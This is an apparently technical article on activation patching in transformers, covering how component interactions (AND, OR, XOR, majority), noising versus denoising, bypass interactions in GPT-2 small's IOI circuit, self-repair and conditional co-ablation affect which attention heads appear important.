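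| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Majority | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 | −2 |
| Addition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

In the three-way OR, noising any one component or any pair has no effect, although the three together determine the output. A larger OR also shows no effect until the experimenter noises every input at once. Denoising one input at a time reveals an OR of any size, because each input restores the output on its own.

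That remedy fails when the output is the majority vote of three components. Noising one component leaves two at 1, and denoising one leaves two at 0, so no single patch changes the output. It changes only when at least two components are patched together.

The majority's third-order term is −2 because the three pairwise interactions sum to 3, while noising all three components has a joint effect of only 1, the same as noising two. Jansma (2023), in *Higher-Order Interactions and their Duals Reveal Synergy and Logical Dependence Beyond Shannon-Information*, defines a third-order interaction as the change in a pairwise interaction when a third variable changes, which makes the −2 easier to interpret. When C is 1, the majority is 1 if either A or B is 1, so A and B form an OR with a noising interaction of +1. When C is 0, both A and B must be 1, so they form an AND with an interaction of −1,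 a change of −2.

A pairwise interaction always depends on the state of the other components. This is also true in Jansma's work, which uses the logarithms of the probabilities of observed states rather than patching. Each interaction there has a "dual", the same quantity measured against a different background state, much as denoising starts from the counterfactual run and noising from the clean one. Interactions and their duals together distinguish all six two-input logic gates (AND, OR, XOR and their negations).

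The choice of starting state also affects how many terms a description needs. Under noising, an OR of any size has one non-zero interaction, while an AND of three has seven. Under denoising, an AND of any size has one, while an OR of three has seven. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) studies interactions between the parts of a prompt. It computes AND interactions with the Möbius formula, and OR interactions with the same formula but with the kept and masked parts swapped.

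Gong and colleagues prove that removing a set of other components changes C's effect by the sum of all the interactions, of every order, between C and members of that set. In the three-way OR, two comparisons are enough to show that C's noising effect rises from 0 to 1 once A and B are removed. But the terms in the sum can cancel. In the majority, C has no effect in the intact model and none after noising A and B, because the output is then already 0. The interactions linking C to the other two are +1, +1 and −2, which sum to 0. Noising only A would have revealed C's role, because C's effect then rises to 1.

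### XOR and the problem of averages

An XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. If the inputs are (1, 1) on the clean prompt and (0, 0) on the counterfactual one, the output is 0 on both. Changing one input flips the output to 1, but changing both leaves it at 0. The individual noising effects are −1 and −1 and the joint effect is 0, so the interaction is +2. These values can't be divided by the gap between the two unpatched runs because that gap is zero.

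Researchers usually choose a counterfactual prompt with a different answer, which would exclude this pair. An XOR's answer changes only if exactly one input changes. The other input has the same value on both prompts, so patching it has no effect. A single counterfactual that changes the answer therefore can't reveal both inputs. Researchers can find both by using two counterfactuals, one for each input, or a single counterfactual that changes both inputs and keeps the answer the same.

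XOR also doesn't fit the three types that Chen and colleagues use. When both inputs differ between the prompts, changing either one alone alters the output in both directions of patching, so their rule would classify the XOR as an addition.

Averaging effects over prompts can hide an XOR completely. Suppose both inputs are independent coin flips, and the experimenter patches A with its value from another random prompt. Half the time the new value equals the old one and the output doesn't change. Otherwise the output rises or falls by 1, equally often. The average effect is therefore 0, although the average absolute effect is 1/2.

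Taking absolute values solves this problem only if it is done after computing the interaction. For the random XOR, the average absolute effect is one half for A, for B and for both together. Subtracting the averages for A and B from the average for both would give an interaction of −1/2, which resembles an AND. The right procedure is to compute the interaction for each pair of prompts and then average its absolute size. Here the interaction is +2 or −2 on the quarter of pairs where both inputs differ and 0 on the rest, so its average absolute size is one half, although its signed average is 0.

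Gates can cancel in the same way. If two components form an AND on half the prompts and an OR on the other half, noising either one alone has an average effect of 0.5 and noising both has an average effect of 1, exactly as if their effects added. A histogram of the interaction over prompts would show peaks at −1 and +1, whereas addition would give a single peak at 0.

The mix of prompts also determines whether an XOR input seems to matter by itself. In *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025), Jansma calculates the average effect of switching one input when the other is 1 with probability p. The size of this effect is |1 − 2p|, which is 0 when p = 0.5 and 0.8 when p = 0.9. So when one input is nearly constant across a dataset, the other looks like an ordinary cause.

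Kořenek, Sanda and Hlinka (2025), in *Higher order definition of causality by optimally conditioned transfer entropy*, argue that when the two inputs to an XOR are fair coins, the cause of the output is the pair and neither input alone. Neither input carries information about the output by itself, but together they determine it. In Pearl's terms, an input has no total effect on the distribution of the output, but it has a direct effect once the other input is fixed. Kořenek et al. would draw a single link from the pair to the output, to distinguish an XOR from a sum in which each input is informative alone. The same reasoning extends to parity, which is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1. If the inputs are fair coins, knowing all but one of them gives no information about the parity.

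### The number of combinations

The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples, 17 million sets of four, and about 2 × 10^43 sets in total. The formula reuses the results for smaller sets, so each new set needs one more patched run per pair of prompts. With 1,000 pairs of prompts, testing every triple would take 487 million runs. Patching each head separately at each of 15 token positions increases the count to 2,160 units, which form 2.3 million pairs.

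Finding every interaction among k components takes 2^k runs, including the unpatched one, so a full analysis is realistic only for a small number of components. It takes 8 runs for the three name movers of the IOI circuit, 1,024 for ten components, and 67 million for all 26 heads in the circuit. Treating each of the circuit's seven functional groups of heads as a single component reduces the total to 128 runs, but the interactions inside a group then become part of that group's effect.

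Stopping at pairs saves a lot of work but can miss interactions among three or more components, as in the three-way OR. Patching the whole set in one extra run provides a partial check. Subtracting all the single effects and pairwise interactions from the joint effect gives the total of the higher-order interactions. A large total is proof that some exist, but positive and negative interactions can also cancel and leave a small one.

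### Synergy and redundancy

Information theory has terms for these cases. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, criticize AI researchers for using "synergy" to mean several different things and recommend partial information decomposition, a framework Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced in 2010. It divides the information that two sources carry about a target into four parts: redundant information, which either source provides alone; information unique to the first source; information unique to the second; and synergistic information, which only the two together provide.

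For an AND of two fair coin flips, each input carries about 0.31 bits of information about the output, and the two together carry 0.81 bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin flip. These measurements give three equations for four unknowns (the redundancy, the unique information in each input, and the synergy), so the method also needs a definition of redundancy. A common choice is the smaller of the two single amounts, here 0.31 bits, which leaves no unique information and 0.5 bits of synergy. For an XOR, each input carries no information about the output on its own, and the pair carries 1 bit, all of it synergy.

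The decomposition gives the same values for an OR of two fair coin flips as for the AND, so it can't distinguish the two gates, whereas their noising interactions have opposite signs. However, a single signed number can't separate redundancy from synergy when both are present. For the AND, adding the information from each input alone and subtracting the information from both together gives −0.19 bits, which is the redundancy minus the synergy. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives this ambiguity as a reason for dividing information into separate, non-negative parts.

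"Synergy" is also a poor label for a positive interaction in a patching experiment, because it fits the ordinary meaning of the word only under denoising. Under noising, the interaction is positive for an OR, where either input is enough, and negative for an AND, where both inputs are required.

*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) applied the decomposition to language models. It recorded the activity of attention heads on prompts from six kinds of task, computed synergy and redundancy for all pairs of heads, and found that the middle layers were the most synergistic. Riedl and Rosas explain that the calculation uses the size of each head's output from token to token and measures how two heads' activity is related over time. Two heads can be statistically synergistic without either influencing the behaviour under study, so showing influence requires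 an intervention, such as changing both heads and checking whether the answer changes. Riedl and Rosas report that removing the more synergistic heads did disproportionate damage on complex tasks.

Jansma's version is based on interventions from the start. It replaces information with the largest change in the average output that one can cause by setting a component, or a set of components, to chosen values. The redundant part for two components is the smaller of their single effects, and the synergistic part is what only joint control can achieve. If each input is otherwise 1 with probability p, the results are:

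| Output | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.1 redundant, 0.9 synergistic | 0.5 redundant, 0.5 synergistic | 0.9 redundant, 0.1 synergistic |
| OR | 0.9 redundant, 0.1 synergistic | 0.5 redundant, 0.5 synergistic | 0.1 redundant, 0.9 synergistic |
| XOR | 0.8 redundant, 0.2 synergistic | 0 redundant, 1 synergistic | 0.8 redundant, 0.2 synergistic |

When p is low, the inputs of an OR gate are usually both 0, and setting either one to 1 switches the output on, as in denoising. When p is high, the inputs are usually both 1, and switching the output off requires setting both to 0, as in noising. The inputs are therefore mostly redundant when p is low and mostly synergistic when p is high, so a claim that two components are redundant is incomplete without the inputs on which it holds.

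Jansma also tried the method on a small language model that rates the sentiment of film reviews, treating added words as the interventions and keeping the sign of their effects. Adding "horribly bad" to "this movie is" had a strongly negative redundant effect, because either word signals a bad review. In "really bad", the negative effect was unique to "bad". "Not bad" had a strong positive synergy. It also had some negative redundancy, because the model treats "not" and "bad" as negative when each appears alone.

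Both decompositions become unmanageable with fewer components than the Möbius formula for patching effects, because they count every way in which groups can share an influence, such as redundancy between A and the pair B and C. They have 4 terms for two components, 18 for three and 166 for four, whereas the Möbius formula has 3, 7 and 15 interactions. Riedl and Rosas put the practical limit for a full information decomposition at five sources. Researchers also haven't agreed on a measure of redundancy, and some of the properties they want from one are incompatible. Calculating the interactions in a patching experiment doesn't require choosing such a measure, because every term in the formula is the measured result of a run.

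## What a single-component score hides in real transformers

An attention head in a trained transformer shares the residual stream with every other component, so it can interact with any combination of them. There are too many combinations to test them all. But Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that adding one patched run to an ordinary noising test is enough to measure a head's interaction with everything else taken together. They also prove that every noising score includes this interaction, whether or not the experimenter measures it.

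### Four runs

When an experimenter patches a head in layer 9, the rest of the model receives the head's output and the bypass, which is everything earlier layers have written to the residual stream plus the outputs of the other heads in layer 9. Either part can come from either prompt, so there are four possible runs. Let Y be the logit difference in a run, with 1 marking a part from the clean prompt and 0 a part from the counterfactual prompt.

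| Run | Bypass | Head | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Clean | Y(1, 1) |
| Noising | Clean | Counterfactual | Y(1, 0) |
| Denoising | Counterfactual | Clean | Y(0, 1) |
| Counterfactual | Counterfactual | Counterfactual | Y(0, 0) |

The noising effect is Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0), and the denoising effect is Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0). Both measure what happens when the head changes from its counterfactual to its clean value, but with a different bypass. Subtracting one from the other gives

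noising effect − denoising effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0)

The right-hand side is the interaction between the head and its bypass, which the paper calls INT. So

noising effect = denoising effect + bypass interaction

Head 9.9, the strongest name mover in the IOI circuit, shows how large the last term can be. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of prompts, with three unrelated names in the counterfactual, and reported effects in raw logit difference. Putting the clean value of 9.9 into the counterfactual run raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than for any of the other 143 heads. Taking it out of the clean run lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, because the bypass interaction was −2.281:

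2.575 − 2.281 = 0.294

By noising effect, the head comes twelfth.

The bypass interaction has the opposite sign to the pairwise interaction under noising, because applying the pairwise formula with the bypass as the second component gives the same four terms with every sign reversed. It is negative when something else can produce the head's effect, as in an OR, and positive when the head has an effect only in combination with the rest of the model, as in an AND. It is zero for a component that only passes on what an earlier one wrote, with no other route to the output, because such a component has the same effect in both directions.

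Statisticians who study mediation call a variable a recanting witness if it feeds both the path under study and a route around it. The natural indirect effect then fails to isolate the path. In a transformer, the residual stream creates such a variable at every layer.

### Distance and curvature

The size of the bypass interaction depends on how much the component's contribution and the bypass change between the prompts, and on how the later layers respond. Let z be the residual stream just after the component has written to it, and let Ψ(z) be the logit difference that the rest of the model computes from z. Changing the prompt from counterfactual to clean shifts the component's contribution by a vector δ_M and the bypass by δ_B. If z′ is the counterfactual stream, the streams in the four runs are z′, z′ + δ_M, z′ + δ_B and z′ + δ_M + δ_B, which are the corners of a parallelogram.

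The denoising effect is the change in Ψ along one side of the parallelogram, and the noising effect is the change along the opposite side. The two can differ only if the slope of Ψ changes on the way across, and second derivatives measure how a slope changes. Integrating once along each direction gives an exact formula:

bypass interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram. It follows that the interaction can't exceed the length of δ_M times the length of δ_B times the greatest curvature of Ψ in that region.

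Suppose the stream is a single number z, the output is Ψ(z) = z², the counterfactual stream is 0, the component adds 1 and the bypass adds 2. Denoising the component raises the output from 0 to 1. Noising it lowers the output from 9 to 4, an effect of 5. The interaction is 5 − 1 = 4, which is the product of the component's addition (1), the bypass's addition (2) and the second derivative of z² (2). If the output instead levelled off as z grew, each addition would raise it by less than the one before, and the interaction would be negative.

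The interaction is zero if the component or the bypass has the same value on both prompts. It is also zero if neither contribution changes the other's effect in the later layers, as in any linear function. Real transformers are not linear, because attention multiplies queries by keys and turns the results into weights that sum to one, MLP neurons use nonlinear activation functions, and normalisation rescales the whole residual stream. Ψ also includes the chosen measure, so measuring probability instead of logit difference adds another nonlinearity.

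Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the prediction about distance on six IOI heads by moving each head's patched value in steps from clean to counterfactual. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance, becoming more negative for head 9.9 and more positive for 8.6, an S-inhibition head. The formula follows from calculus, but the experiment also showed that the curvature stayed fairly constant over the range that patching covers.

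The formula also helps explain why Vig and colleagues found little sign of interaction among attention heads when they studied gender bias. According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, the two prompts in each pair were so similar that the activations hardly differed between them. The interaction is also very small in the networks that some benchmarks compile from known programs.

### How far the two rankings disagree

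If bypass interactions were small, noising and denoising would rank the components nearly the same way. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of several models by both methods and compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

The correlation was 0.989 on subject-verb agreement, where the counterfactual only changes a singular word to a plural one. It was 0.919 on the IOI task when the counterfactual swapped the two names, and 0.826 on gender bias. But it fell to 0.509 on IOI when the counterfactual had three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated. It was about as low (0.517) on the greater-than task, where the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. In GPT-2 medium, it was only 0.15.

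These correlations cover every head, including the many that hardly matter, whose order is close to arbitrary. In the IOI results for GPT-2 small, the heads ranked 19th and 123rd by denoising differ by less than 0.03 in logit difference. So a low correlation does not by itself show that the two methods disagree about the important heads. Checking that requires comparing individual heads, and in GPT-2 small the disagreement there is just as striking.

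Two rankings can also agree closely and both be incomplete. With the names swapped, the two IOI rankings nearly match, but both leave out the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads. The swapped prompt repeats a name, like the original, so the signal these heads send barely changes.

### Patterns among the IOI heads

The next table gives results for nine of the circuit's 26 heads, using a counterfactual with three unrelated names. Ranks run from 1 (most positive) to 144 (most negative).

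| Head | Group | Denoising effect (rank) | Bypass interaction | Noising effect (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.821 (3) | −0.443 | 0.378 (10) |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | −0.368 | 0.113 (20) |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
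| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 | 0.544 (5) |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 | 0.451 (7) |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | 0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues distinguish three patterns. In the first, which they call backup compensation, the interaction is negative, meaning the head has a large effect by itself but adds little when the rest of the model also has clean input. All three name movers fit this pattern. Head 9.6 is the extreme case. Noising it raises the logit difference, so a researcher who only ran noising would conclude that this head, the second most effective name mover, hurts performance.

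Five of the eight backup name movers also fit this pattern. Of the other three, 9.7 has a clearly positive interaction (0.181), and 11.9 and 11.2 have interactions close to zero. Wang and colleagues had already noticed that the backup group is mixed.

In the second pattern, the denoising effect is near zero and almost the whole noising effect is interaction. The duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads show this pattern, and the S-inhibition heads show it a little less clearly. These heads signal which name occurred twice and where. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the counterfactual prompt has no repeated name for them to detect. It also lacks the original names, "Mary" and "John". Restoring a signal about position can steer the name movers towards "Anna" or "Peter", but they can't copy names that aren't there, so the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" hardly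 changes. The interaction is a kind of AND because the signal matters only when the original names are also present.

Heads in the third pattern lower the right answer's logit directly but do less damage when the rest of the model has clean input. Only the two negative name movers show this pattern, and 11.10 barely does, with an interaction of 0.021. With only two examples, it is hard to say whether this is a general type.

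Each ranking therefore misses a different part of the circuit. The top 26 heads by noising include 19 of the circuit's 26 but miss name mover 9.6 and four of the backups. The top 26 by denoising include only 14. They include all the name movers and seven of the eight backups, but only one of the four induction heads and none of the duplicate-token or previous-token heads. Together, the two lists contain 23 of the circuit's 26 heads, along with between 12 and 19 heads from outside it. The three still missing (10.7, 11.10 and 11.2) have large negative scores that put them at the very bottom of both rankings, so sorting by absolute size would find them.

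Patching S-inhibition heads in pairs with heads from other groups helps explain some of these interactions. All 36 pairwise noising interactions with the heads that supply their input (duplicate-token, induction and previous-token) are negative, as they would be in a chain. The strongest is −0.503, between 8.6 and 5.5. All eight interactions with the negative name movers are positive, and the largest is 0.630, between 8.6 and 10.7. A chain may explain these too. If the S-inhibition heads also help direct a harmful head to "Mary", noising them also removes some of the harm, and the joint effect is greater than the sum of the separate effects.

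### Running both directions

The practical lesson is to run noising and denoising on the same pairs of prompts, keep any component with a large score in either direction, and treat a gap between the two scores as a sign that components interact. For the heads of GPT-2 small, this takes 290 runs per pair of prompts instead of 146.

If noising a component has a smaller effect than denoising it, something else may be able to do the component's job, so the next step is to noise it together with likely substitutes. If denoising has the smaller effect, the component probably depends on something that the counterfactual run lacks, so the next step is to denoise it together with other components.

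The two scores have to be on the same scale. This is easy with raw effects, but harder when the researcher searches in each direction and compares the resulting lists of connections. Chen and colleagues, who sort connections into gates this way, warn that if one search is less strict, it will keep some purely additive connections that the other drops, and these will look like AND or OR gates.

For 22 of the 26 IOI heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts was larger than the magnitude of its mean, so it is also worth looking at single prompts before interpreting an average.

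A gap shows that the component's effect depends on the rest of the model, but not how. A negative gap means diminishing returns, which can come from a dedicated backup, but also from an output that levels off. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the AND and OR gates of Heimersheim and Nanda don't cover every case, because different relationships between heads can produce the same sign.

The absence of a gap between the two scores proves even less, because both can be zero for components that interact. This happens for each component of a three-way majority vote. Similarly, head 11.2 in GPT-2 small has a bypass interaction of only 0.002 but interacts strongly with the name movers as a group.

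Patching a component in both directions tests it in only two settings, one with everything else clean and one with everything else counterfactual. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) tested settings in between. They replaced every possible subset of ten IOI heads with average values (1,024 subsets in all) and recorded how much each head contributed in each setting. Depending on which of the other nine heads were active, head 10.0's contribution ranged from −0.245 to 0.783, and head 8.6's from 0.320 to 1.815. They therefore report the extremes rather than a single signed score.

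Their results also provide a partial check on the IOI findings. When they scored heads one at a time, all three name movers again looked minor, at −0.052 for 9.9, 0.153 for 9.6 and −0.235 for 10.0. But 10.0 looks harmful here, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a negative noising effect for 9.6 and a positive one for 10.0. The different replacement values may explain this disagreement. The finding that name movers look weak on their own seems more reliable than any one head's exact score.

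### Whether to remove the interaction

Vaidyanathan and colleagues advise reporting the bypass interaction as a diagnostic that shows where a ranking can't be trusted, although a researcher who wants to know what one head does may see it as contamination and want a score without it. They take this view from epidemiology. In *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) argued that a term many statisticians considered a nuisance often corresponds to something real.

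One of their simplified examples is acid reflux, which inflames the gullet and can eventually cause cancer there. If the reflux stops, the inflammation heals, so inflammation leads to cancer only while the reflux continues, and its effect is entirely interaction. Strong radiation can permanently damage the ovaries or testes, causing infertility long after the exposure has ended, with no interaction. In patching terms, denoising the inflammation would have no effect and noising it would have a large one, while both directions would give the same result for the radiation damage. A doctor would want to know which kind of disease it was, but could not learn this from a score with the interaction removed.

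The obvious ways to remove the interaction also have drawbacks. Using only the denoising effect misses the heads that detect the repeated name. Choosing very similar prompts shrinks the interaction but hides every component that responds to what the prompts have in common.

Another way is to stop later components from reacting to the patch. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) noise a set of heads while holding some of the later heads at their clean values, and average the results over many such choices. With ordinary noising, the backup name movers scored 0.74 as a group and the name movers 0.14. The new method reversed the order, with 0.60 for the backups and 1.16 for the name movers.

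That matches the accepted account of the circuit, but the same idea improves circuit finding only slightly. *Slaying the Hydra* used it to train an automatic search and tested the search on five tasks in three models. One score, with a maximum of 1, measured how much of the behaviour disappeared when the experimenters patched the circuit. With one setting per model, the search averaged 0.65, compared with 0.64 for simply ranking heads by their noising effects. Both methods averaged 0.59 on a second score, which measured how much of the behaviour the circuit preserved by itself. Choosing the best settings for each task raised the search's scores to 0.67 and 0.61, but the experimenters chose those settings using the same scores. Holding all eligible later heads at their clean values made the circuits worse in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-1.7B, it made them more specific to the task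 but worse on the other two scores.

The score from each of these methods depends on context. Denoising measures a head in a counterfactual setting, and holding later heads fixed measures it in a model where those heads can't respond. Either may be right for a particular question, but reporting both directions loses less information than choosing one. So far there is little evidence that removing the interaction leads to better circuits.

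The evidence that interactions indicate a head's role is weaker, because it comes largely from one circuit. Wang and colleagues had already sorted the IOI heads into groups, partly by knocking out whole groups at once, and without those labels we couldn't recognise a negative interaction as backup. The groups are also unusually distinct. Vaidyanathan and colleagues acknowledge that where a function is spread over many components, the interactions would mix several relationships and be hard to interpret. The low correlation in GPT-2 medium suggests that large interactions aren't limited to GPT-2 small, but it doesn't show that they distinguish heads by role in the medium model.

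Their only other case study concerns the early MLPs of GPT-2 small on the greater-than task. An earlier analysis had described these MLPs mostly as a chain, in which each relies on the ones before it. A chain should produce negative pairwise interactions under noising, and the first MLP does interact negatively with each of the next three. But the second and third interact positively. Removing the second lowers the logit difference by 0.374 and removing the third lowers it by 0.517, while removing both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. The two seem to overlap in function and partly compensate for each other's removal. Nobody had removed these MLPs in combination before, so there is no independent account to compare this with.

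## How to find components that act only when others fail

In the earlier example of overdetermination, Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a bottle at the same moment. Suppose instead that Suzy's rock gets there first. Billy's rock hits nothing, but it would have broken the bottle if Suzy had missed. Philosophers call this preemption.

Mueller argues that counterfactual tests systematically miss such causes. Stopping Billy changes nothing, so his rock looks irrelevant. Mueller expects simple removal to identify Suzy's rock as a cause, but it does so only if Billy's rock is an imperfect backup. If the backup is perfect, stopping Suzy changes nothing either, because Billy's rock breaks the bottle instead.

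A small network shows why the usual remedy of patching in both directions is not enough. The input x is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt. Component A copies x, component B copies x only if A is 0, and the output is A + B.

| Components patched | Noising effect | Denoising effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

Denoising finds A but can't find B, because B is inactive in the clean run and its cached clean value is therefore 0. B shows up only if the experimenter noises A first. Testing B then lowers the output from 1 to 0. Mueller considers preemption easier to handle than overdetermination because a researcher can remove the components already found and test the rest again.

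### Early evidence of self-repair

Wang and colleagues found the first well-known case in the IOI circuit. They knocked out the three name movers and measured the direct effect of every other head, which is what the head's output adds to the logits through the residual stream, excluding any change it causes in later components. According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, Wang's team listed eight heads as backups because each had a direct effect above a 2% threshold after the knockout. Only four of the eight behaved much like name movers.

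McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a seven-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model. They used 1,209 factual prompts and replaced one layer's output at a time with its output on other prompts. On most prompts and in most layers, removing a layer changed the model's output by less than the layer's direct effect. The change should have been at least that large, since later layers also lost an input. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

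Late MLPs were a second source of compensation. They often lowered the logit of the model's preferred answer, but lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted the answer was removed. At middle layers, the two sources together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The MLPs' share grew with depth, and at layer 23 of 32 they accounted for almost all of the compensation.

Wang and colleagues had suggested that backups come from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network. DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

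Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the search to single heads, ordinary text and several families of models. They defined self-repair as

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the right token's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. One study replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and examined the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was greatest. Self-repair occurred for many heads in later layers, but it was incomplete and erratic, and for the same head it could be negligible on one token and exceed the whole direct effect on another.

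Some of this compensation occurred even for heads in the last layer of a model where no attention or MLP layer came after them. Normalisation caused it. Before computing the logits, a model divides the final residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number, which scales up the other components' contributions. Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, of which a head contributes 0.5, and removing the head scales up the rest by 2%. The remaining 14.5 becomes 14.79, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. On average, normalisation made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication because they had to cap extreme values at 0% and 100%.

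The other mechanism involves a few opposing neurons. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3, because the neuron stops subtracting. The last MLP of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, and in over 40% of cases the strongest of them made up for at least 10% of the removed head's direct effect. Different neurons did this on different prompts, and many others changed slightly in ways that largely cancelled out.

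Normalisation compensates for the missing head as a side effect of its arithmetic, and the opposing neurons were already active before the head was removed. Neither mechanism is therefore much like a backup that acts only when another component fails.

### Conditional co-ablation

In July 2026, Gong and colleagues turned the idea of removing known components and testing again into a systematic search, which they call conditional co-ablation. (Ablation means removing a component by replacing its output, here with zero by default.) The steps are:

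1. Choose a primary set, the components that may have backups. For the IOI task, these are the three name movers.
2. Run the intact model and save the logits of all possible next words.
3. Remove each candidate by itself and measure the size of the change in the logits.
4. Restore the candidates, remove the whole primary set, and save the new logits as a second reference.
5. Keep the primary set out, remove each candidate again, and measure the size of the change from the second reference.
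6. Subtract the size in step 3 from the size in step 5, and rank the candidates by this growth.

GPT-2 small has 141 heads besides the three name movers, so the search takes 284 runs per prompt. Gong and colleagues used 96 prompts, but using only 16 gave nearly the same result.

Their measure of size doesn't require knowing the right answer. Let pᵢ be the intact model's probability for word i, vᵢ the change in its logit, and v̄ the average change weighted by those probabilities. The size of the change is

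Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²

averaged over prompts. This is the variance of the logit changes, with probable words counting most. It is zero when all logits move by the same amount, since that leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

Removing the primary set, as we saw earlier, changes a candidate's effect by the sum of all its interactions with that set. To see why, suppose the set contains A and B, and the candidate is C. Once A and B are gone, C's effect is e(A, B, C) − e(A, B). Writing both joint effects as sums of interactions, every term without C cancels, leaving

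I(C) + I(A, C) + I(B, C) + I(A, B, C)

The first term is C's effect in the intact model. Subtracting it leaves the sum of the two pairwise interactions and the third-order one. The same subtraction works for a primary set of any size, so two measurements per candidate give the total interaction but not its separate terms. Pairing each candidate with each name mover would take about twice as many runs and would not measure the higher-order interactions.

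However, the ranking depends on growth in a squared size, not on this total. If a candidate's effect rises from 1.0 to 1.2, its square grows by 1.44 − 1.00 = 0.44, while the square for a silent backup whose effect rises from 0 to 0.5 grows by only 0.25. A component that already mattered can therefore outrank a true backup. Using the ratio of the two sizes instead of their difference favours silent components, but the ratio becomes unstable when the original effect is close to zero.

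### What the search finds in the IOI circuit

With the prompts that Gong and colleagues used, GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 2.57. They removed the name movers and the backups separately and together:

| Heads removed | Sum of single losses | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing the name movers reduces performance by only 0.28, and removing the backups reduces it by 0.30. Removing both reduces it by 1.30, so the interaction between the two groups is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72.

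They scored the ranking by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, where chance is 0.5. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone from the intact model scored 0.603, and the best standard score for the intact model, a gradient-based estimate called AtP*, reached 0.665. Using only each head's effect after the name movers were removed scored 0.758, so most of the improvement from 0.758 to 0.941 came from subtracting the head's original effect.

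The result depends on which heads are removed. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, Gong and colleagues selected the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to task performance and size of the change in the logits. Using these as primary sets gave an average score of only 0.40, so the backups don't respond to just any damage of that size.

Despite the high ROC-AUC, only four of the eight backups were among the eight highest-ranked heads, and about six were in the top 20. The backups could also be found without removing any heads, by ranking heads on how closely the strength of their output followed that of the name movers in the intact model, with a ROC-AUC of 0.93. Gong and colleagues prove that a backup and a useless head can have identical activations, gradients and single-removal effects, but the proof doesn't apply to this score, which compares heads with each other.

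They therefore tested whether the selected heads do the repair. After removing the name movers, they fixed the outputs of the top eight heads to their values in the intact model, so that these heads couldn't respond to the removal. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the eight known backups and 0.27 for random heads. But it fell by 1.97 for heads chosen by shared activity, and by 1.36 for those chosen by AtP*, which included none of the known backups. A large fall therefore shows that the heads' response matters, but not that they are the backups.

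In another test, Gong and colleagues measured whether a circuit reacts to losing the name movers as the full model does. They replaced the heads outside the circuit with average values, removed the name movers, and compared the change in logit difference with the change in the full model. They call the gap between the two changes incompleteness. It was 0.47 for a circuit without the backups, 0.24 after they added the top eight heads, and 0.50 after they added random heads instead. Wang and colleagues' full circuit scored 0.30. The lowest incompleteness, 0.18, came from adding the heads with the largest effects after removal, but these match the known backups poorly, so a small gap is also weak evidence that a researcher has found the right heads.

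The most specific test removed the name movers together with either the selected heads or the known backups, then compared the resulting logit differences. They were 0.99 apart on average, compared with 1.24 when random heads were used instead of the selected ones. The selected heads therefore matched the known backups better than random heads did, but not closely.

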